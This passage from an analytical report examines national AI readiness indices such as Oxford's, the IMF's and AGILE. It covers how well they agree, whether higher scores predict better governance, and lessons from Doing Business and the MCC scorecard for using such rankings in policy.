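| Section | With Oxford's governance and ethics | With the IMF's regulation and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| IMF: regulation and ethics | 0.85 | – |
| Global Index: government frameworks | 0.76 | 0.73 |
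| Global Index: government actions | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Tortoise: government strategy | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| AGILE: governance instruments | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| AGILE: governance effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| AGILE: governance environment | 0.02 | −0.15 |

The 0.85 correlation between the Oxford and IMF indices is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used World Bank governance scores in those editions. The correlations with the Global Index on Responsible AI are better evidence, since its researchers collected laws and programmes country by country. Even that index is not fully independent, because the data used to adjust its 2024 edition for effectiveness may reflect the same general opinion of a government as the World Bank's sources.

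The AGILE Index hardly agrees with Oxford's or the IMF's on governance. The six correlations in the last three rows average 0.14, but its total correlates at 0.50 with Oxford's and 0.72 with the IMF's. Most of this agreement probably comes from AGILE's remaining pillar, the level of AI development, which correlates at 0.84 with Oxford's section on innovation and 0.81 with the IMF's on digital infrastructure. So the totals can agree fairly well because the indices agree about technology and wealth, even though their compilers have very different ideas of which governments regulate AI well. The AGILE correlations cover only 40 countries, which lowers them, but the development pillar covers the same 40 countries and still reaches 0.8.

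### Readiness and what follows from it

If readiness is worth measuring, countries with higher scores should later do better on some outcome. Scores and outcomes are strongly linked across countries. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found that the Oxford and IMF scores combined accounted for about 82% of the variation in the UN's e-government index, again partly because the indices share some inputs. The Oxford score also correlated at about 0.65 with the World Bank's measure of political stability, which has less in common with it.

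They also tried other measures in place of the Oxford score. Countries in the top tenth on the Oxford or UN index were 0.62 to 0.66 standard deviations ahead of the rest on measures of governance, while countries in the top tenth for broadband were only 0.45 ahead. A readiness index predicts governance somewhat better than a count of internet connections, but some of that advantage must come from the governance data the index contains.

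None of this shows that raising a country's score improves anything, because rich and well-run countries have both high scores and good services. A fixed-effects regression accounts for such lasting differences by comparing each country only with itself in other years. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues ran one on about 177 countries between 2019 and 2023 to test whether a rise in readiness came before a rise in the e-government score, and the estimated effect was close to zero. They also compared countries up to three years before and after they adopted their first national AI strategy, and again found no clear change. This weakens the case for giving countries many points for having a strategy.

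However, the test by Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. The UN publishes its e-government scores every two years, and the researchers filled the gaps by carrying the last score forward. When they used readiness in 2022 to predict e-government in 2023, the 2023 score was really the 2022 score, so it could not reflect an improvement that took a year to arrive.

Zakharkina (2025), in *Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?*, compared countries' scores on the Oxford index with their yearly scores on the Chandler Good Government Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The data cover 97 countries from 2021 to 2024. In a model that uses differences between countries as well as changes within them, a score ten points higher on the Oxford index is associated with a good government score 0.039 higher. Within countries, a ten-point rise is associated with a fall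 of 0.008, which is not statistically significant when the standard errors allow for repeated observations of each country. The 95% interval runs from about −0.021 to +0.005, so the data fit poorly with a gain as large as the differences between countries would suggest.

This is the more informative null result, though four years is a short time for a government to improve. Year-to-year changes in the Oxford score are also partly noise, as China's swings in rank suggest, and that noise pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Zakharkina is still right to advise governments against treating a higher readiness score as a route to better government, since there is no good evidence that it is one.

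The one positive finding is weaker than it appears. Spivakovskyy, Kesoyan and colleagues (2026), in *E-government development*, compared Oxford scores with the UN e-government index in 170 countries in 2020, 2022 and 2024. They found a highly significant within-country coefficient of 0.17, which cannot be read as points per point because they transformed both variables first. They write that the effect remains after controlling for changes common to all countries, but the coefficient they print comes from a regression with no year effects. Governments almost everywhere moved services online during and after the pandemic, so if readiness scores were also rising, the two measures would move together even if neither affected the other.

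In their own analysis of Stanford's scores for 36 countries, adding year effects changed the coefficient from 0.24 to −0.41, and neither figure was statistically significant.

Spivakovskyy and colleagues also conclude that reforms within countries matter more than lasting differences between them. They base this on a model that includes each country's average readiness. When every country has the same number of years of data, the within-country coefficient in that model must equal the fixed-effects coefficient, which is 0.17. They report 0.35, so the averages they entered were probably wrong, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

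All of these outcomes are themselves composite indices of how well governments work. No study here tests whether readiness predicts an outcome specific to AI, such as how often officials use it or how often a regulator stops a harmful system.

### What agreement can prove about invariance

High agreement between indices is weak evidence that they treat all groups of countries alike, because a correlation can stay high despite a bias that affects only some countries. Suppose index 1 is unbiased and its scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, about the same as Oxford's. Index 2 is identical except that it gives ten extra points to every fifth country, say those that publish their policies in English. If these countries are otherwise typical, the two indices still correlate at 0.97. In the middle of the Oxford table, a ten-point difference corresponds to about 27 places.

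If both compilers give the extra ten points, the correlation goes back to 1. Latin America may be a real case of this. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, countries in the region score below others with similar incomes by 9.0 points on the Oxford index, 6.4 on the IMF's, 10.0 on AGILE and 12.7 on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The region's governments may really be less ready than their incomes suggest, or all four compilers may miss policies that exist only in Spanish or Portuguese and services that run outside formal programmes. Levy Yeyati thinks both are true. Agreement among the indices doesn't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, and the repeated rows make the gaps look more certain than they are.

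Disagreement is more informative, provided it follows a pattern. An analyst can regress one index on another and check whether the countries of one region, language or type of government mostly lie on the same side of the line. If they do, the two indices treat that group differently. The compilers may be measuring different things, which the analyst can check by comparing only the sections on the same topic. If the pattern remains, at least one index is probably biased for or against the group, and the analyst has to check the documents and survey answers behind the scores to find out which.

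## Which policy uses are justified

Governments set targets for their place in AI rankings and announce when they rise. Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI aims for a place among the "top 15 countries globally in AI", according to Levy Yeyati's IDB study, and Egypt's communications ministry publicised the country's climb in the 2025 Oxford table. The Saudi target names no index, so whether it is met may depend on which one is used, since a country's place can differ widely between indices. Donors use governance scores to decide which countries to help, although no major donor seems to use an AI index for this yet.

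Whether these uses are reasonable depends on how accurate the score has to be for each decision and on what governments do once they know that others are watching it.

### How rankings change what governments do

The best evidence comes from Doing Business, a World Bank report that ranked countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a firm. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the ranking. Officials in half of these countries, usually the head of state, publicly committed to reaching a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted to move the country from 109th place to 40th, and Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

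By 2015, more than 50 governments had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with a committee made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with committees gained about 1.03 places per reform, against 0.55 for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms partly for their effect on the rank. The two groups had similar incomes, growth and starting ranks. But the World Bank had no record of when each committee began, so some countries may have risen before they had a committee.

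Publishing the ranks seems to have had only a small effect of its own. The World Bank began publishing data online about starting a business in 2002, and began ranking all countries in 2006. Doshi and colleagues compared 134 countries before and after 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, they found that the cost of starting a business fell by about another 5% and the number of procedures by about 2%, both significant only at the 10% level. The time and the minimum capital required showed no clear change. The Bank first ranked every country in the same year, so there is no unranked group for comparison.

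They also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All read the same figures on growth, inflation, unemployment and income for an unnamed emerging economy. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third learned nothing about its rank. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group was 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than the second. Compared with the third group, a good rank raised willingness by only 0.15 points, which was not significant, and a bad rank lowered it by about 1 point. With controls for the investors' backgrounds, the reduction from a bad rank shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer clearly significant. Governments therefore have some reason to fear a low rank, but the effect is probably smaller in practice because real investors know much more about a country than four figures.

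The evidence is much thinner for AI rankings. Levy Yeyati argues in the IDB study that governments "invest for the index", and gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the IMF and AGILE indices existed. The Act is therefore not a valid example of good scores on those indices reinforcing the European Union's ambition to regulate AI, as Levy Yeyati also suggests.

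Levy Yeyati also writes that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indices such as Oxford's, even where they had almost no budget to carry them out. Levy Yeyati calls this evidence "anecdotal" in a footnote, which is fair, because a government might publish in English to reach investors or donors, and a poor country may lack a budget for its strategy simply because it is poor. But governments did have an incentive to publish, because a strategy alone could lift a country many places in the 2023 Oxford index. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether governments publish strategies more often just before an index's cutoff date for evidence.

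### Aid by cut-off: the Millennium Challenge Corporation

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is an American aid agency that offers poorer countries large, multi-year grants called compacts. It chooses them partly by a scorecard, whose rules it sets out in MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The scorecard has 22 indicators from outside sources, and four of them, including control of corruption and rule of law, match the World Bank governance indicators. A country passes the scorecard if it meets three conditions:

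- It passes at least 11 of the 22 indicators.
- It passes the indicator for personal freedom.
- It passes either control of corruption or government accountability.

MCC compares countries within income groups because richer countries tend to score better. To pass most indicators, a country must score above the median of its group. Three indicators have fixed limits instead: inflation must be 15% or less, and scores must be above 17 out of 40 for government accountability and above 25 out of 60 for personal freedom.

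| Income per head | Countries in the group | Of which US law bars from aid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,155 | 46 | 11 |
| $2,156 to $4,495 | 30 | 5 |
| $4,496 to $7,855 | 29 | 1 |

Grouping countries by income removes bias that affects all countries at the same income level, but not bias that differs within a group. For example, Kenya and Senegal are both in the poorest group, so Kenya will still have an advantage if experts find English-language evidence more easily than French.

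Medians also make each country's result depend on other countries. The poorest group's median includes eleven countries that cannot receive aid, among them North Korea and Syria. If all eleven score below the median on some indicator, 23 of the group's 46 countries pass. Without those eleven, only 17 of the remaining 35 would. A country can also fail because it got richer. If the median for control of corruption is −0.7 in the poorest group and −0.4 in the next, a country with a score of −0.55 passes until its income rises past $2,155. It then fails, although its government is no more corrupt than before.

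The scores are too imprecise for a sharp cut-off. If control of corruption scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 within the poorest group (a guess) and a typical margin of error of ±0.31, about 18 of the 46 countries are too close to the median to place confidently above or below it.

MCC reduces this problem by counting passes across 22 indicators, so an error in one rarely decides the outcome, and by treating the scorecard as only one part of the decision. Its board acknowledges gaps, delays and missing detail in the data, and uses its own judgement to interpret the results. On 17 December 2025 the board selected only Ecuador for a new compact, according to MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026*. Judgement can correct a misleading score, but it also lets the board consider factors unrelated to governance. Under the 2026 rules, the board is to weigh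 trade, opportunities for American businesses and "America First priorities".

The 2026 scorecard also relaxed the rule on corruption. A country that failed control of corruption used to fail the whole scorecard, but a good score for government accountability can now make up for it. Saldinger (2025) reported in *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* that the changes loosened key criteria and would let more countries qualify. Anyone who wants aid to reward honest government may regret this. Statistically, though, the new rule is easier to defend, because one noisy score measured against a moving median can no longer disqualify a country by itself.

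MCC is still operating, with less money in reserve. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million and includes the cancellation of $385 million in unspent funds from earlier years.

Governments organise themselves around the cut-off. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on how the country could move from the scorecard to a compact, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). In November, allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported that Liberia had passed 12 of the 22 indicators; with two fewer, it would have failed. The article calls this a decline from 2023, when Liberia passed 14 of 20, but the indicators have changed since then, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

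### Why the World Bank ended Doing Business

Doing Business began in 2003 and grew to cover 190 countries. Other publishers, including the World Economic Forum and the Heritage Foundation, built its indicators into their own indices, and MCC used some of the indicators to help choose countries.

In August 2020 the World Bank announced that staff had reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. It paused the next edition, commissioned a series of reviews, and ended the report in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank's board, found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It linked the changes to China's data to pressure from within the Bank, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. Conversable Economist's *The World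 Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) traces that pressure back to national governments. The 2018 edition ranked China 78th, about the same as the year before, but corrected data put it 85th.

Changing a few indicators was enough to avoid an embarrassing fall of seven places. If the World Bank had published only the raw data, there would have been much less to gain from changing them. The Bank also sold advice on business reforms to some of the governments it ranked, including China and the United Arab Emirates. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the Bank's own evaluators report that staff repeatedly told them they were worried about a conflict of interest, but that the governments and stakeholders they interviewed were not. Oxford Insights is in a similar position because it publishes an index and advises governments. Nothing suggests that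 this has affected its scores, but an outside audit of its data would be a sensible precaution.

Doing Business also had a measurement problem, because it mostly recorded what the law required. Researchers compared it with the World Bank's surveys of firms and found that the formal rules had little to do with what firms experienced. Some firms in countries that ranked low on construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries that ranked high. The evaluators also describe a country that had thoroughly streamlined its construction permits, but where firms still had to meet an official at the end of the process who expected a bribe. An AI index that gives points for laws without checking enforcement can have the same problem.

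The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), has three pillars: regulations, public services, and how efficiently firms can get things done. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, specialists answer questionnaires for the first two and firms provide the data for the third. B-READY also considers the interests of workers, consumers and the environment, which critics such as trade unions had accused Doing Business of neglecting. The Bank is introducing it in stages, with 101 economies in the 2025 edition and wider coverage planned for 2026. B-READY reports scores by pillar and topic and sorts economies into fifths, but does not publish an overall ranking.

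The World Bank left out the league table, but the press has published rankings anyway. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs, reforms power business confidence* reported that the Philippines ranked 53rd of 101 and that the government aimed to reach the top fifth. Assahifa's *World Bank Report Ranks Morocco Second in Africa for Business Climate* gave Morocco a combined score of 63.44, up from 62.41 in the first edition. Over the same period, the Bank was still refining its method and had doubled the number of economies. Leaving out the league table makes rankings less prominent but doesn't prevent them, because anyone can average three pillar scores and sort the result.

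### Eight uses and what they require

The table lists common uses of a readiness index, starting with the least demanding.

| Use | Comparability it needs | Do present AI indices supply it? | What would make it safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a discussion | Almost none | Yes | Stating how the index defines readiness |
| Finding gaps in single indicators | None between countries, if officials can check the evidence | Mostly | Publishing the evidence behind each score |
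| Separating countries far apart | Any bias must be much smaller than the gap | Mostly, but not for closed or poorly documented countries | Checking that the gap appears in a second index |
| Comparing similar countries | Invariance within the group, and small errors | Rarely | Comparing policies and single indicators instead of totals |
| Following one country over time | The same method and the same strictness in both years | Only for a few matched indicators | Rescoring the earlier edition by the new method |
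| Research on many countries | Errors that are unrelated to the other variables, or that the model includes | Partly | Publishing margins of error |
| Allocating money by cut-off | Invariance across all candidates, and small errors near the cut-off | No | Several indicators, a sliding scale and a right of appeal |
| Praising or blaming small moves in rank | Invariance across countries and editions, and errors smaller than one place | No | Reporting what the government did instead |

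A ranking can start a useful discussion even if it is partly wrong. If Switzerland's low score on policy capacity leads its parliament to ask whether the country needs a more detailed AI plan, that question is worth asking whatever the answer. The World Bank's evaluators interviewed 20 of the Bank's experts, who were overwhelmingly positive about using Doing Business to open talks with governments, but only 26% of the views they expressed supported using it to monitor or evaluate reforms.

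Single indicators are useful to a government because it can check them against what it knows. If an index gives a country zero for AI supervision, the government can find out whether the country has no supervisor or has one that the researchers missed. The first would be a gap in policy, and the second a gap in what the government publishes. This check does not require scores to be comparable across countries.

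Officials shouldn't assume that a country's lowest indicator is its most urgent problem. The World Bank's evaluators reviewed ten memos advising governments on improving their Doing Business scores, and found that the recommendations rarely drew on other sources. In Rwanda, expensive energy and a shortage of skills held firms back more than anything on the Doing Business agenda. A country with weak AI rules may likewise have a more urgent problem with electricity.

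For comparisons between countries, the disagreement between indices gives a rough idea of how large a gap should be before anyone relies on it. The Oxford and IMF indices correlate at 0.86 in one study and 0.93 in another. Suppose that all their disagreement is error and that both indices have equally much of it. With a standard deviation of 16 points, an Oxford score then has a typical error of

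16 × √(1 − *r*)

which is 4.2 points if *r* is 0.93 and 6.0 points if it is 0.86. The typical error in the gap between two countries is √2 times larger, so the gap must be about 10 to 14 points to be significant at the 10% level. In the middle of the table, that is roughly 27 to 38 places.

This is only a rule of thumb. The two indices disagree partly because they measure different things, which makes the rule too strict. Their disagreement also leaves out errors they share, which makes the rule too lenient. The rule supports a statement such as "Denmark is readier than Chad" and rules out most comparisons between neighbours in the table. It doesn't protect against a large bias in a single country's score, such as the one Iida and colleagues suspect for China.

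Similar countries are easier to compare because invariance is more likely to hold among them, as it did among public servants in Bangladesh and Nepal. But similar countries also tend to have similar scores, and the gap between them is then smaller than the error. A ministry in Finland would learn more from reading how Denmark supervises AI in its public services than from the small difference in their total scores. A regional index can help with such comparisons if one team reads every country's documents in their original languages.

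Comparing a country's scores over time removes any constant bias, but only if the compiler keeps the same method. Until compilers rescore earlier editions with the current method, a government should track a few facts, such as how many staff its regulator has, rather than its total score.

Researchers can tolerate more error than governments if they correct for it. On the same assumptions as above, 7% to 14% of the variation in Oxford scores is error, so a regression that uses those scores as a predictor will underestimate the effect by the same percentage. Dividing the estimate by 0.93 or 0.86 corrects for this. Correcting for errors that rise with income or press freedom is harder, because the researcher needs some idea of how large they are.

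Allocating money by a cut-off score is much riskier. If a donor supported only countries with an Oxford score above a line in the middle of the table, a country that deserves a score five points above the line would still miss out 12% to 20% of the time, and about 40 to 50 countries would be too close to the line to place with confidence. A sliding scale makes errors less serious. If the grant rises steadily from nothing at 40 points to $100 million at 60, an error of six points changes it by at most $30 million. With a single cut-off at 50, the same error can cost a country the whole $100 million.

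The effect of missing data also depends on whether a donor rewards good policy or need. MCC rewards good policy, so a government that publishes little is likely to lose money. A donor that wanted to help the least ready countries would have the opposite problem, because such a government would look needy. Nauru, whose 2023 score included a good deal of data from richer neighbours, would have looked less needy than it was.

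It is never safe to praise or blame a government for moving a few places in a ranking, because the correction of the 2025 Oxford table alone moved many countries that far. A journalist can instead report that a country passed a law, hired inspectors or missed a deadline.

### Formats without a league table

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology does not rank countries. It helps governments apply the organisation's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and leads to a national report on law, society and culture, education and science, the economy, and technology. Levy Yeyati points out in the IDB study that the more local detail an assessment includes, the harder it is to compare countries. Readers can still compare single answers, such as whether a country has a data protection law. The main weakness is that an assessment made with a government may be less frank than one made without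 it.

Bands, such as B-READY's fifths, can separate countries with almost equal scores, as the AGILE Index's tiers do. Governments then aim for the next band, as the Philippines does. A better design would have three groups: countries clearly above the average, countries clearly below it, and countries that the data cannot separate from it. The middle group might be uncomfortably large, but its size would accurately reflect the limits of the data.

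Profiles show the scores for each component without adding them up. For B-READY, the World Bank found that many governments do reasonably well on the rules for property and construction and on how those rules work in practice, but less well on the public services that connect the two. An average would have hidden that. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, uses OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators on AI in a similar way, to describe the different resources of the United States, China and France. Tran concludes that the indicators largely don't measure whether institutions can correct a mistake or give up a technology that isn't working. A profile makes such an omission easy to see because it lists what was measured.

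Levy Yeyati's proposal in the IDB study combines a ranking with something closer to the UNESCO approach. For the first tier, the Composite Readiness–Preparedness Index, the compilers split the existing indices into their components and sort these into six pillars: governance, innovation, infrastructure, skills, inclusion and adoption. Where two components measure the same thing, they keep one and use the other as a check. They then rescale the components from 0 to 1 and average them within each pillar.

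The second tier, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, has a common foundation for every country and optional modules on innovation, economic transformation, social resilience and development. Each country chooses the modules that fit its strategy, and government, business and civil society set the weights together. The index measures progress towards the country's own goals, so Uruguay's improvements in digital government would count even if it did not overtake Estonia.

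Removing duplicated components is an improvement because it stops the same data from counting several times. But the first tier keeps every error in its remaining components. If the Oxford researchers missed a Bolivian programme because its documents were in Spanish, the new index will miss it as well. It also still ranks countries, so governments would have the same reason to try to raise their positions.

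The second tier removes much of that incentive, but because governments set their own goals, it also gives them an incentive to choose easy ones. Levy Yeyati wants to keep this tier separate from decisions on aid and loans to prevent gaming. That is a good rule, but publishers can't easily enforce it. MCC adopted Doing Business data for its own purposes, and any donor could do the same with published scores from a voluntary index.

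### The case for keeping rankings

People pay attention to rankings. Between 2010 and 2017, Doing Business got more media mentions than seven rival business indices combined, according to Doshi and colleagues. A 2005 World Bank staff paper explained the appeal of a single rank by comparing it with sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Within a year of the first full Doing Business ranking, governments including those of Algeria, Malawi and Mali had asked the World Bank how to improve their standing.

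Reformers can use that pressure at home. A minister who wants to simplify a procedure can point to a low rank when officials who benefit from the delays resist. Some committees that governments set up to climb the Doing Business ranking later took on wider problems. Morocco's extended its work to new topics and to regional governments, and Indonesia changed more than 70 laws, many of them outside anything the index measured. The World Bank's evaluators found that the Bank's surveys of firms, which arguably gave better information, led to action far less often than the ranking did. A less accurate index may therefore do more good if governments are more likely to act on it.

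The strongest argument for rankings is that they push governments to improve. That argument would carry over to AI if governments had to do something valuable to climb the table, but at present climbing often requires them to publish a document. Neither Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues nor Zakharkina found clear signs that a strategy or a higher score improves government. Pressure to climb would mostly produce more strategies, and it would most burden countries with few officials to spare.

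The attention that rankings get would do more good if compilers ranked countries on one thing that governments can change and outsiders can check, such as the share of public-sector AI systems with a published risk assessment. A government could still cheat by publishing empty assessments, so someone would have to read a sample. But officials would have to assess some systems to improve their country's rank.
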